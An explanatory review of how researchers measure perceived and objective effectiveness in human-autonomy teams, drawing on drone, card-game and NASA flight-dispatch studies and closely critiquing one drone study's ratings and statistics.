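# Measuring perceived team effectiveness in human-autonomy teams

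## What is a human-autonomy team, and what does it mean for one to be effective?

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous agent working interdependently, in distinct roles, toward a shared goal. The agent is a computer system with some freedom to decide and act without being told to, such as a drone that picks out what to photograph. Research papers use "human-agent team" and "human-AI team" to mean nearly the same thing. Much of the research on these teams comes from human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together. This research borrows many of its terms from the psychology of human teams, including "effective", which psychologists were using in several senses well before anyone studied teams that included machines.

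### Teammate or tool

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had one person run a surveillance mission with four simulated drones. The drones detected and photographed objects on the ground, and each picture then needed a label (friendly, enemy or neutral) to keep the mission map accurate. The person and the drones share the goal of an accurate map and have different jobs. They also depend on each other, because the operator relies on the drones to find objects, and finding an object doesn't help the mission until it is labeled correctly.

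Agency, the capacity to act on one's own initiative, comes in degrees, and engineers often describe it with a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help with a decision. At level 4 it suggests one answer, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion once the person approves, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Rebensky and colleagues ran their mission at levels 1, 4, 5 and 7. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020), a review of 76 empirical studies, sets the threshold for a team at level 5, because a computer below that level can only narrow down or suggest options. By that rule, the operator had teammates at levels 5 and 7 and tools at levels 1 and 4. However, the levels describe only the labelling decision. The drones found and photographed objects by themselves in all four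 versions of the mission, so a machine can be a teammate for one function and a tool for another.

Other researchers define teaming differently. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 scoping review, reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, which must also involve social bonding. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a broader definition, under which an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently. The system need not resemble a human, since people also team well with animals, and calling it a teammate does not mean that people give up control over it.

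Researchers use the term "human-AI team" loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted the teams in 53 papers into five distinct types. In one study they cite, a person and an AI use face recognition to let permitted staff into a building. In another, two people and an AI fly a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli object that the "team" part of the usual definitions seems to rest on little more than a perception that the AI is a teammate.

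Defining a team by whether people perceive the AI as a teammate could exclude many of the teams in the literature. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people at work tend to see AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate. Researchers would also need a questionnaire just to establish whether there was a team to study. Interdependence, roles and discretion, by contrast, are features of the task that a reader can check in a study's description of its method.

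Calling a group a team brings no benefit by itself. In *Why Teams Don't Work*, the organisational psychologist J. Richard Hackman (1998) warned against managers who declare everyone under one supervisor a team without giving the group a clear boundary or a task for which its members answer together. When he and his colleagues studied 33 work groups of many kinds, he judged that probably four were effective. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a similarly discouraging finding that combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

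### From inputs to outcomes

Much research on team effectiveness uses the input-process-outcome (or "output") framework, which the psychologist Joseph McGrath proposed in 1964. *Team Effectiveness 1997-2007* (Mathieu, Maynard and colleagues, 2008) describes inputs as the conditions that enable or constrain a team, including its members' abilities, the structure of its task and the organisation around it. Processes are the members' interactions as they work on the task. Outcomes are results that somebody values, including the work itself and the members' feelings about the team. In the drone mission, the operator's experience and the drones' level of autonomy are inputs, the exchange of alerts and confirmations is a process, and the finished map is an outcome.

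Mathieu and colleagues divide the middle of this scheme into processes, which are things members do, such as coordinating, and what researchers call emergent states, which are the feelings, motives and shared understandings that arise as a team works. Trust is an emergent state, and so is cohesion, meaning members' attachment to the team. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that social factors of this sort, familiar from human teams, are central to human-autonomy teams as well. Later parts of the scheme can also affect earlier ones. If a drone mislabels several targets on one mission, the operator may trust it less on the next and check more of its work.

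Process includes communication, which is the exchange of information, and coordination, which is the timing and sequencing of actions that depend on one another. One can work while the other fails. The National Academies describe a study in which software filled one of the three seats in the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages with its human crewmates in a restricted form of ordinary language, but it did not anticipate what information they would need. They had to ask for it, which delayed the work on targets, and they gradually adopted the software's way of working until coordination broke down across the whole crew.

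A crew's task performance is what it gets done, such as how many usable photographs it takes or how many targets it labels correctly. Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), in *Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, use "team effectiveness" more broadly, to cover both the result and how the members worked together to reach it, because factors outside the team can determine whether it succeeds. For example, a badly coordinated crew may label every target correctly on an easy mission, while a well-drilled one may fail because a camera breaks.

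Researchers therefore cannot infer the quality of teamwork from a performance score, though they have often tried. Hackman (1983), in *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness*, found that studies of groups usually explained their results by assuming how members had behaved, and rarely measured what they did.

Effectiveness also differs from efficiency, which is how much a team achieves for the time, effort or money it spends. If two crews each deliver an accurate map but one takes twice as long, both are equally effective at the task and the slower crew is less efficient. The distinction blurs when speed is part of the goal, as in a search for survivors.

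### Hackman's three criteria with a machine on the team

Hackman's 1983 paper also sets out three criteria for an effective work team. Its output should meet or exceed the standards of the people who receive or review it. Its way of working should maintain or strengthen the members' ability to work together on later tasks. And the experience should satisfy the members' personal needs more than it frustrates them. Hackman called these standards modest. Human teams that fail one criterion often fail the others too. Hackman observed in 1998 that when a team goes wrong, its clients are dissatisfied and its members grow disillusioned and become less able to work together.

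The criterion of acceptable output applies equally well to teams that include a machine. A commander who needs the map can judge it without knowing which labels came from a drone. Hackman chose the people who receive the work as its judges because few teams in organisations have a sound objective index of their output, and because other people's assessments affect what happens to a team more than any index does. He allowed exceptions, such as when the client is competing with the team. A laboratory mission usually has no client, only a score from the simulator and a rating from the operator, who is a member of the team. Neither is the judgement Hackman had in mind, and a study that reports the operator's rating as "team effectiveness" substitutes a team member's judgement for the client's without saying so.

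The capacity to work together again changes more when a member is a machine. Among people, it depends on goodwill, resentment and shared habits. Software can start every mission in the same state it started the last one, so much of the change between missions is in the human's skill at working with the agent and willingness to rely on it. But if the agent learns on the job, or its developer updates it between missions, it may no longer behave as the operator has learned to expect. Short experiments can show little of this because, as Hackman remarked of laboratory groups, the participants come in, do the task and go home.

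In current practice, researchers ask only the human members about satisfaction. *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams* (Schelble, 2025) lists satisfaction with the team and satisfaction with the AI teammate as separate outcomes, and an operator could well be content with one and annoyed by the other. There are also fewer people to ask. A researcher can compare or average the answers of a five-person crew, but in a team of one operator and four drones, "member satisfaction" is one person's opinion.

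In *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026) asked 50 researchers which measures from the Team Diagnostic Survey, an established questionnaire for human teams, also matter for teams of people and AI. The researchers considered all seven of the survey's effectiveness measures important. These measures cover task performance, the quality of group processes and members' satisfaction, much like Hackman's criteria. The answers are expert opinion about four example teams, including a warehouse crew with robots and a shepherd with dogs. They support continuing to consider these criteria, but they cannot establish that a questionnaire for human teams gives sound results when a teammate is a machine.

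### Scores, ratings and the terms for judging them

Objective performance is what the team achieved, as a researcher scores it from logs or against a known correct answer. Perceived team effectiveness is a person's own judgement of how well the team achieved its goal. Rebensky and colleagues collected both kinds of data. The simulator recorded performance automatically, and the operator filled in several surveys after each mission. The two can differ. For example, an operator who approves a drone's wrong label without noticing will remember a success, although the log contains an error.

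An objective score still depends on human choices. Schelble gives the example of a scoring scheme from an earlier command-and-control study, in which a team starts with 1,000 points and loses some for missed waypoints, missed photographs, alarms and warnings. An alarm carries a weight of about 393 and a warning about 112, so whoever set the weights treated an alarm as three and a half times as important as a warning. Different weights could reverse the ranking of two crews. The score is objective because anyone who applies the scheme to the same log will get the same number, whatever the crew members thought of their work.

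Ratings need a different kind of scrutiny, which uses terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. An item is one question or statement that a respondent rates, for instance "Our team reached its goal", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A multi-item scale is a set of items on one subject whose ratings the researcher combines into a single score. The construct is the attribute the researcher wants the score to capture, such as effectiveness, coordination or trust.

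Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random measurement error. It is low when much of the difference between operators' ratings comes from accidents such as a misread question or a hasty tick. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the intended construct. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, if operators consistently give higher effectiveness ratings to drones with more attractive displays, the scores will be steady but a poor guide to whether the team reached its goal.

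## Why ask people about effectiveness when performance can be measured?

Most experiments on human-autonomy teams produce a performance score without a questionnaire. Adding one takes participants' time and raises problems of reliability and validity, so researchers need a reason to expect it to provide information that the task log lacks. They usually give four reasons: people's impressions may affect how they later treat the agent, some parts of effectiveness aren't captured by a score, some tasks have no correct answer to score against, and users can often identify what is wrong with a design. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and most of it concerns ratings of trust or liking, with little on ratings of effectiveness.

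### Impressions and later behaviour

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether trust carries over from one decision to the next. Participants worked through 30 problems in a row with advice from a simulated AI. On each problem, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task.

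The higher this rating was, the more often participants switched to the AI's answer the next time it differed from their own. Some participants were doctors diagnosing written cases. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The correlations between trust and switching were very high (0.80 to 0.95), partly because the researchers pooled everyone's answers at each trust level before calculating them, which averages out much of the variation between individuals. Pooled data also can't rule out that people who trust machines in general gave high ratings and accepted a lot of advice, without changes in impression affecting anyone's behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a lower correlation of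 0.425 between people's trust in the AI and their tendency to follow its recommendations, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

A further experiment gives a better reason to ask. Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer whenever a participant's last trust rating was 4 or lower. At those moments, final decisions were 10 to 19% more accurate than in a group that never saw explanations. Showing explanations on every problem did not help as much. The researchers could not accurately infer trust from the interaction logs alone, so in this task the ratings gave them useful information that they could not get from the logs.

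Impressions may also affect whether people want to work with an agent. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 301 people each play a round of a coin-collecting game with an artificial partner. Players earned points for any coin, but taking coins of the partner's colour left the partner worse off. Participants rated the partner's warmth and competence, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their ratings predicted this choice better than their scores did (Nagelkerke's R², a measure of fit, was .24 for the ratings and .10 for the score).

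However, only warmth helped predict the choice. Rated competence, which is much closer to effectiveness, had no detectable relationship with the choice. The experiment therefore supports asking people what they think of an agent, but gives no particular support to asking how effective the agent or the team was. The players' interests also partly conflicted, so a partner's good intentions may have mattered more than they would in a team with a shared goal.

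### Differences that a score does not show

Hackman's criterion that teamwork should satisfy members' needs is hard to assess without asking the members. Ratings can also show differences between agents that scores miss. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021), 29 people played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can exchange only a few kinds of hint. Each person played with two agents, one that followed hand-written rules and one that had learned the game through practice.

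Scores with the two agents did not differ detectably, but participants clearly preferred the rule-based agent and rated it better on nearly every question about teamwork, trust and understanding. On several questions the gap came from experienced players, while novices rated the agents about equally. A researcher with only the scores would have called the agents interchangeable and missed that experienced players disliked one of them.

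Some developers now use ratings to check for this problem. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which introduces a method for training game-playing agents, asked participants to rate each agent on fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work. The paper used these ratings to argue that its agent achieved higher game scores without its partners perceiving substantially worse teamwork.

A rating that differs from the score may still be uninformative, because the difference may only be random error. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants who won a game with an AI teammate gave it an average trust rating of 3.36, compared with 2.44 from those who lost or drew. Ratings of team cohesion showed a similar gap. The winners may have been crediting their teammate with the result, or the better partnerships may have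 won more often. The study had only 21 games, too few to separate these explanations. If the result did influence the ratings, a study that reports both the score and the rating is partly counting the same thing twice.

### Tasks without an answer key, and faults in a design

McKee and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may be especially useful where objective measures are poorly defined or inadequate. For example, if a passenger falls ill, a dispatcher on the ground may have to help choose another airport. The nearest one may be far from a hospital, while one closer to a hospital may take ten minutes longer to reach. Nobody can fly both routes and compare the results, but a researcher can ask the dispatcher right away how well the decision went.

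Without an answer key, researchers also cannot check the rating. A dispatcher who is confident in a poor choice gives the same rating as one who is confident in a good choice. A panel of experienced dispatchers could judge the decisions without knowing who had made them or with what help. This would still rely on opinion, but it would be closer to the outside judgement that Hackman had in mind than operators' ratings of their own teams. McKee and colleagues did not test their suggestion, and their own game had a score.

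There is more direct evidence that users can help locate faults. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) gave 241 players of the same card game a button to mark their partner's last move as "questionable". For 43% of the clicks after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. For 13% of the clicks after a discard, the agent had discarded a card known to be playable.

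Such blunders were rare when the agents played with one another. The team's final score correlated only weakly with ratings of teamwork and could not have shown which moves annoyed people. The game log could have shown the blunders, but not whether the human player noticed or minded them.

Participants' comments can also show how a system could be improved. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues describe a series of NASA experiments on software that recommends airports for diverted flights. One participant was unsure whether an early version prioritised weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement. The next version displayed the factors behind each recommendation and their weights.

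In both cases people responded to a single move or a particular display. A low rating for "Our team was effective" would have alerted the designers to a problem without helping them find it.

### What objective measures record

The simplest objective measure is a mission score. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* gives the example of a search-and-rescue competition that scores each team on the victims it finds, minus penalties. The paper points out that such a score does not show how much of the work the human and the robot each did. A skilled operator can make up for a bad design, and the score will not show that this happened.

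Errors such as missed targets, wrong labels or collisions are easier to interpret, and researchers can count them. But a crew can avoid errors by attempting less, so a count means little without the number of opportunities. In a plain count, a robot arm brushing a wall also counts the same as one smashing into it, which is why Fong and colleagues recommend recording the type of contact as well.

Time measures include resolution time, which runs from the start of a problem to its solution, and intervention response time, which is how long a robot in difficulty waits for help. Fong and colleagues divide this wait into four parts: delivering the robot's request, noticing it, understanding the situation and planning, and carrying out the plan. Only the last three depend much on the operator and the interface, so if the network is slow, the total response time will make a good operator look inattentive.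 Time measures also don't show how good the solution was.

Other measures show how much attention a robot needs. Neglect tolerance is the length of time a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Together they give an estimate of fan-out, the number of similar robots that one person can control effectively:

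fan-out ≈ 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

In an example from Fong and colleagues, an operator spends five minutes entering a route and the robot then drives itself for an hour. The fan-out by this formula is 1 + 60/5, or 13. While the first robot drives, the operator has time to set up twelve more.

The estimate assumes that the robots never need help at the same moment and that the operator loses no time switching between them. It also depends on what performance the researcher considers acceptable, since a lower standard produces a longer neglect time and a larger fan-out. A large fan-out is not always the aim. Fong and colleagues observe that each of the large drones then in use by the US military needed many people to operate it, which may make sense when the aircraft is valuable. Fan-out measures how many robots one person can manage, so a team with thirteen robots may still fail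 at its task, for example by searching the wrong building.

Military testers also separate measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance records how well a person or system carries out a function, such as the percentage of targets that a drone labels correctly. A measure of effectiveness records whether the work achieved its purpose, such as whether a convoy that used the map avoided the enemy. A team that labels targets correctly but too late can score well on performance and badly on effectiveness. Measures of effectiveness are closer to what commanders care about, but they depend more on luck, the weather and the enemy, so a poor result is harder to trace to the team. In this usage, "effectiveness" means an observed result rather than anyone's opinion.

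Objective measures can also rank the same teams differently. In *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, a flight-simulator study, one version of an automated pilot steered around dangerous enemy ships by itself, while the other needed the human operator to step in. With the first version, the aircraft took less damage but missions took longer. Which team was more effective depends on how important it is to avoid damage compared with finishing quickly.

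Researchers can fill some of these gaps without a questionnaire. *Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* (2022) proposes five measures of teamwork and applies them to several ways of dividing spacecraft maintenance between people and robots. The five measures revealed features of the interaction that measures of performance and efficiency alone had missed. Behavioural measures of coordination, such as the timing of messages, serve a similar purpose. The limits of mission scores are therefore a reason to measure more than the outcome, and ratings are only one way to do so.

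### Six dispatchers and a diversion planner

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, 2017), a study carried out with NASA, examined the version of the diversion software that explained its recommendations. Four dispatchers and two pilots took the role of an advanced dispatcher, following about 30 simulated aircraft at once and helping those in trouble. The emergencies included a lavatory fire, an open cargo door and a sick passenger.

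Each participant worked through one scenario with a set of teaming tools and one without. The software ranked possible airports in both scenarios. With the tools, it also displayed the factors behind the ranking, let the operator change the factors' weights with sliders, and provided an electronic checklist that divided the jobs between operator and machine.

The researchers asked operators to rate their workload from 1 to 5 at regular intervals, timed flight plan changes that had a clear start and end, and used cameras to record which displays the operators looked at. Workload ratings were lower with the tools, but the timed changes took over 50% longer on average.

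| Per flight-plan change | With tools | Without tools | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 101.2 | 63.7 | .026 |
| Looking at the diversion planner | 53.6 | 27.5 | .009 |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38.0 | 20.7 | .10 |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 | 15.5 | .06 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tools had no effect. The differences in total time and in time spent on the planner are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although six people is a very small sample.

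Judged by time alone, the tools made the team slower, but judged by workload ratings alone, they helped. The gaze records suggest why both could be true, since operators with the tools spent most of the extra time looking at the planner. Moving the sliders does not fully explain this, because the average time on the planner was still 41.9 seconds when nobody moved one, though this difference was less certain (p = .08). Operators may have been weighing the software's reasons, which could lead to better decisions, or struggling with a crowded screen.

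The drop in time spent on other displays is just as hard to interpret. Strybel and colleagues had expected this time to indicate how much operators were checking the software's advice. The drop could mean that operators had become less careful, or that the tools had put the information they needed in one place.

The study did not measure whether the aircraft went to the right airports. Strybel and colleagues asked whether the additional time had led to better resolutions, but did not answer the question.

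*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues) reports that its six participants strongly preferred the tools for efficiency, even though the tools had slowed them down. Their average rating was 8.33 on a scale from 1 (prefer no tools) to 9 (prefer the tools). They were also more confident that their chosen diversions were appropriate, at 7.83 out of 9 with the tools and 6.33 without. They may have taken "efficiency" to mean less effort, which would fit their workload ratings. Their greater confidence could reflect better decisions, or only the reassurance of seeing reasons on a screen.

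NASA's later work somewhat weakens the workload result. Battiste and colleagues describe a follow-up in which 12 airline pilots used similar tools in a flight simulator. The pilots preferred having the tools, but their ratings of workload, trust and situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening around them) did not differ. Battiste and colleagues still wrote in their summary that pilots had reported less workload. They also cited gaze records from the dispatcher study as evidence of lower workload, although Strybel and colleagues had collected those records to see how much operators used the tools.

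### Must a measure of the team be objective?

Strybel and colleagues concluded that measures of human-autonomy teaming must include people's subjective responses, the behaviour of the operator and the automation, and the performance of each and of the whole system. At the system level, they recommend evaluating mission success, safety and efficiency. For the operator, they recommend measuring performance, situation awareness, workload, trust and reliance; for the automation, performance and situation awareness; and for the collaboration, shared awareness, transparency and two-way communication. They also call for studies that include operators of varying skill, routine and abnormal situations, long-term use and enough statistical power to detect changes. Their own study, with six people and two scenarios each, did not meet that standard.

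The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government on security, set a different rule in guidance for military testers. In the summary of *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) wrote that measures of the team need to be "mission relevant, quantitative, and objective". Read literally, this rule excludes the subjective responses that Strybel and colleagues require.

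There is a good case for the stricter rule. A tester advises on whether a system is fit for use, and other people must be able to check the result. Two operators with different standards can rate the same performance a 4 and a 6. Participants may also give the answers they think the experimenter wants, a weakness of self-report that McKee and colleagues acknowledge.

A favourable rating can accompany worse decisions. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, so a tester who treated higher trust as a sign of a better team would have rewarded a dangerous habit. If a rescue team leaves survivors in the rubble, the medic's satisfaction with the robots does not make up for it.

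The dispatcher study, by contrast, supports asking people. Its objective data accurately showed that the tools slowed people down, but a tester who relied on those data alone could have rejected a design that made the work feel easier and might have improved decisions. An objective measure that leaves out decision quality isn't a better guide to effectiveness just because two observers would agree on it. Buyers also need to know things such as whether operators will use the system willingly, which depends on attitudes that operators have little chance to act on in a short test.

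The two positions are closer than the rule's wording suggests. Wojton and colleagues soften the rule in the briefing itself, where they say measures should be objective "if possible". They also insist that testers cannot find a team's weaknesses from mission outcomes alone, because testers want to know whether the team is effective in general, not only on the task they observed.

The framework has three parts: capability, interaction and performance. Capability is what the team can do before the test begins, and includes shared knowledge of the mission and clear roles. Interaction is how the members work together, and performance is the result, including task success, timeliness and decision quality. Interaction includes cohesion and team trust, which the framework defines as an attitude. It also includes the human member's workload, which researchers often measure with a rating scale. A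 tester who followed the whole framework would therefore ask people questions as well as measure performance.

Researchers still disagree about whether ratings are a required part of the evidence or a fallback, and the answer depends on the claim. If the claim is that a team reached its goal, a sound performance score is better evidence than a member's opinion. For claims about workload, satisfaction or trust, people's own answers are more direct evidence than logs, which offer only clues.

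Wojton and colleagues' main example, a search of a collapsed building, calls for both measuring performance and asking people about it. A drone locates survivors, a robot brings them out and a human medic treats them. Testers can use logs to find out how many survivors the team found and how long each one waited. If the medic kept leaving patients to check the robot's reports in person, the logs might show the delay, but the tester would probably have to ask the medic the reason for it.

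## What did one drone study learn from one effectiveness question and one coordination question?

In the drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, the same people flew four versions of one mission, and the researchers scored the missions and asked the operators about them. The researchers wrote their own question about effectiveness, quoting a complaint by Strybel and colleagues that the field lacked suitable metrics. They took one question about coordination from a questionnaire for human teams. The effectiveness ratings differed between versions, but in a different pattern from the performance scores. The coordination ratings hardly differed, and many people skipped the coordination question.

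### Four versions of one mission

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out the ten-level scale of autonomy for people operating underwater vehicles remotely. Rebensky and colleagues named their four levels manual, advice, consent and veto. They left out levels 8 to 10 of the scale because they expected a human to keep supervising such drones for the foreseeable future.

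In every version, each photograph a drone took appeared as an event in a list on the operator's screen. In the manual version (level 1), the operator chose friendly, enemy or neutral from a menu and confirmed the choice. In the advice version (level 4), a message such as "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY" appeared, but the operator still had to choose and confirm the label. In the consent version (level 5), the drone preselected a label in the menu, and the operator confirmed or changed it. In the veto version (level 7), the drone selected and confirmed the label itself, and the event went straight to a list of solved events, which the operator could review and correct. The name "veto" is a little misleading, because on the original scale it is level 6 that lets the operator veto an action beforehand.

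Each mission lasted five minutes and ended with the operator choosing an enemy-free route for a convoy. The drones missed two of 26 targets. When they also did the labelling, they mislabelled two of the 24 they found, so they were about 92% reliable at each job. The researchers told participants to expect about 90% reliability. An operator who thought a drone had missed something could take a picture manually.

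Forty-nine people completed the study. The researchers removed two for limited English and six as outliers on trust ratings and on the number of pictures they took by hand, which left 41. Their average age was 24, and more than half had no experience with drones. Each person flew all four versions, so a habit of giving high or low ratings could not favour one version. The order varied between people, but their only practice mission was in the manual version.

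### Where ratings and results part

After each mission, participants answered the question "How effective do you believe your team was in completing the mission?" At the end of the study, they rated each version separately with questions such as "How effective was the consent condition in assisting you to complete your mission?" Both questions used a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (extremely effective). The ratings below come from the end-of-study question. Workload is the score on the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire in which higher scores mean a more demanding task.

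| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| Wrong routes chosen | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Workload | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |

Participants' ratings only partly matched target accuracy. Accuracy was about equal with consent and veto, and lower with manual and advice. Participants rated consent highest. But they rated veto and manual the same, even though they identified about four percentage points more targets with veto, a statistically significant difference.

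Participants' route choices matched their ratings even less well. They gave their lowest rating to the version with advice, although it had the best route results, with nobody choosing a wrong route. The mission's purpose was to find a safe route, so route choice is closer to what military testers call a measure of effectiveness, and target accuracy is closer to a measure of performance.

Only four people chose wrongly in the manual version, and all four chose correctly with advice. Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. If the two versions were equally good, a four-to-none split in either direction would still happen one time in eight.

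The evidence on target accuracy is firmer, but the best and worst versions differed by only about one target per mission, which operators may not have noticed. The published procedure also includes no step where operators learned their score or whether their route was safe, so they had to judge effectiveness largely from how the mission seemed to go.

Rebensky and colleagues' findings don't fully support their conclusion that consent gave the best results on targets, routes and the correction of drones' mistakes. Advice had one fewer wrong route than consent. They also report that wrong labels went uncorrected more often as autonomy increased, which would put advice ahead of consent on corrections too. With either advice or consent, operators found more of the targets that drones had missed than they did in the manual version. They found the fewest with veto.

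Participants also took the most pictures by hand when given advice. The researchers treated these pictures as a sign of distrust, but operators also used them to record targets that a drone had missed. An operator who took many pictures may have distrusted the drones or simply been a good backup for them. The evidence that picture-taking differed between versions is also weak, because the combined test of trust ratings and pictures narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = .06).

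### What the operators' comments suggest

At the end of the study, participants also wrote what they liked or disliked about each version and why. Several comments suggest that advice scored badly because it saved so little effort. One participant wrote that "it still feels like manual", since the picture still needed checking. Another liked consent because the menu choice was already made, which saved time and attention. This is consistent with the workload scores, in which advice was no easier than manual and consent was about seven points easier.

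Effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the veto version had the lowest workload but only a middling rating. Some participants disliked losing control. One wanted to confirm each label before the drone did, and another described the veto version as rushed. In the manual version, people wrote that they felt involved and trusted themselves to identify the soldiers. The two versions may therefore have received the same 3.7 rating for different reasons, the manual version because it was laborious despite keeping the operator in control, and the veto version because it took control away despite being easy.

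The wording may also have contributed. Advice messages described what the drone "thinks", while consent messages described what it had "marked". Rebensky and colleagues suggest that "thinks" made people wonder about the drone's reasons. Many participants said they second-guessed themselves after a wrong suggestion, and the same people called consent more accurate, although the drones were equally reliable in both versions. The experiment changed the wording and the menu together, so it can't separate their effects.

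The comments are better evidence of how a version felt than of how well it worked. Most participants reported that veto helped them scan and monitor the drones, but they caught fewer of the drones' mistakes with it. If the accuracy figures count all 26 targets, the drones in the veto version would have scored 84.6% without any operator input, and the operators' reviewing and picture-taking raised this to 88.54%, a gain of about one target. The researchers also chose which comments to quote and give no counts for most of them, so a quoted comment may represent anywhere from one to fifteen people.

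The small difference between advice (level 4) and consent (level 5) also limits what the ratings can show about levels of autonomy in general. In the drone mission, the two levels differed only in a preselected menu entry and a verb. If operators could accept advice with one click, it would still be level 4, but they might rate it quite differently. Hoffman, Jonker and colleagues argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that such levels are an incomplete basis for designing complex human-machine teams.

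Not every experiment finds a dip in the middle of the scale. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) compared three levels of automation for brain-controlled robots, and usability ratings rose with each level. The two results do not contradict each other, because this study measured usability rather than effectiveness and used a very different task. Both fit the conclusion of *From testbeds to high-stakes work* that the effect of more autonomy depends on how the person and the machine share control.

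### A question about the team, and a question about assistance

Rebensky and colleagues present the end-of-study ratings as the perceived effectiveness of the team, but the question was about how well a version of the software assisted one person. An operator who thought the team had done very well but the drones' advice had contributed little could reasonably answer 5 to the post-mission question and 2 to the end-of-study one. The end-of-study question is also worded as if the drones were equipment that helps its user, which fits poorly with the paper's title, *Teammates Instead of Tools*.

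Only the post-mission question is about perceived team effectiveness, and the paper gives its wording and scale but no results. The finding that advice scored lowest therefore concerns perceived assistance, not perceived team effectiveness. This difference may partly explain the mismatch with performance, since an operator can complete the mission well even when a version gives little help.

The two questions also differ in timing. By the end of the study, participants had flown every version and could compare them. One wrote, for example, that advice was no more effective than manual. Direct comparison can reveal differences that may not show up in separate ratings, but it also makes each version's rating depend on the alternatives. Advice might have scored higher if nobody had tried consent.

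### Checking the statistics

The paper prints the test of the effectiveness ratings as F(2.10, 8.12) = 3.45, p = .034. F compares the variation between versions with the variation left over, and the second number in the brackets, the error degrees of freedom, depends mostly on how many people took part. For 41 people and four versions, it starts at 40 × 3 = 120. Statistical software then often shrinks both numbers by the same factor, to correct for uneven variation in the differences between versions. The first number has shrunk from 3 to 2.10, a factor of 0.70, so the second should be about

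120 × 0.70 = 84

The printed 8.12 is almost certainly 84.12 with a digit missing. Using 84.12 gives the printed p value and effect size (0.08), whereas 8.12 would give a p value of about .08 and an effect size of about 0.47. The misprint doesn't change the result.

By the same arithmetic, the degrees of freedom for target accuracy (2.41 and 89.15) fit 38 participants rather than 41, as do those for stress and workload. The paper does not explain the difference. The accuracy and effectiveness rows of the table therefore seem to describe slightly different groups, although three people are unlikely to account for the mismatch between the two rows.

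Only two of the six pairwise comparisons among the four versions were significant. Participants rated advice lower than manual (p = .03) and consent (p < .001). Consent's lead over manual and veto could therefore be due to chance, although Rebensky and colleagues cite its top rating as support for calling it the "sweet spot." They also do not report whether they corrected the p values for making six comparisons. If they did not, a simple correction would multiply each p value by six, which would raise the one for manual against advice to .18 and leave only the difference between advice and consent significant.

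### Why the coordination question found so little

The coordination question, which participants answered after each mission, was "To what extent does our team actively work to coordinate our activities with one ..." The average answers for the four versions ranged only from 3.21 to 3.38. The question also had more missing answers than any other in the study, with between 10 and 20% missing in each version, or roughly four to eight people out of 41.

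Even the level of the ratings is uncertain. Mathieu, Luciano and colleagues (2020), in *The Development and Construct Validity of a Team Processes Survey Measure*, wrote the question for human teams and gave it five possible answers, the third of which is "to some extent". Rebensky and colleagues describe a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a very great extent), yet they interpret averages of about 3.3 as "to some extent". An average of 3.3 is slightly above the middle of a five-point scale but more than three-quarters of the way up a four-point scale. The ratings therefore indicate moderate coordination if the four-point scale is a misprint, or a good deal of coordination if the scale is correct and the averages were misinterpreted.

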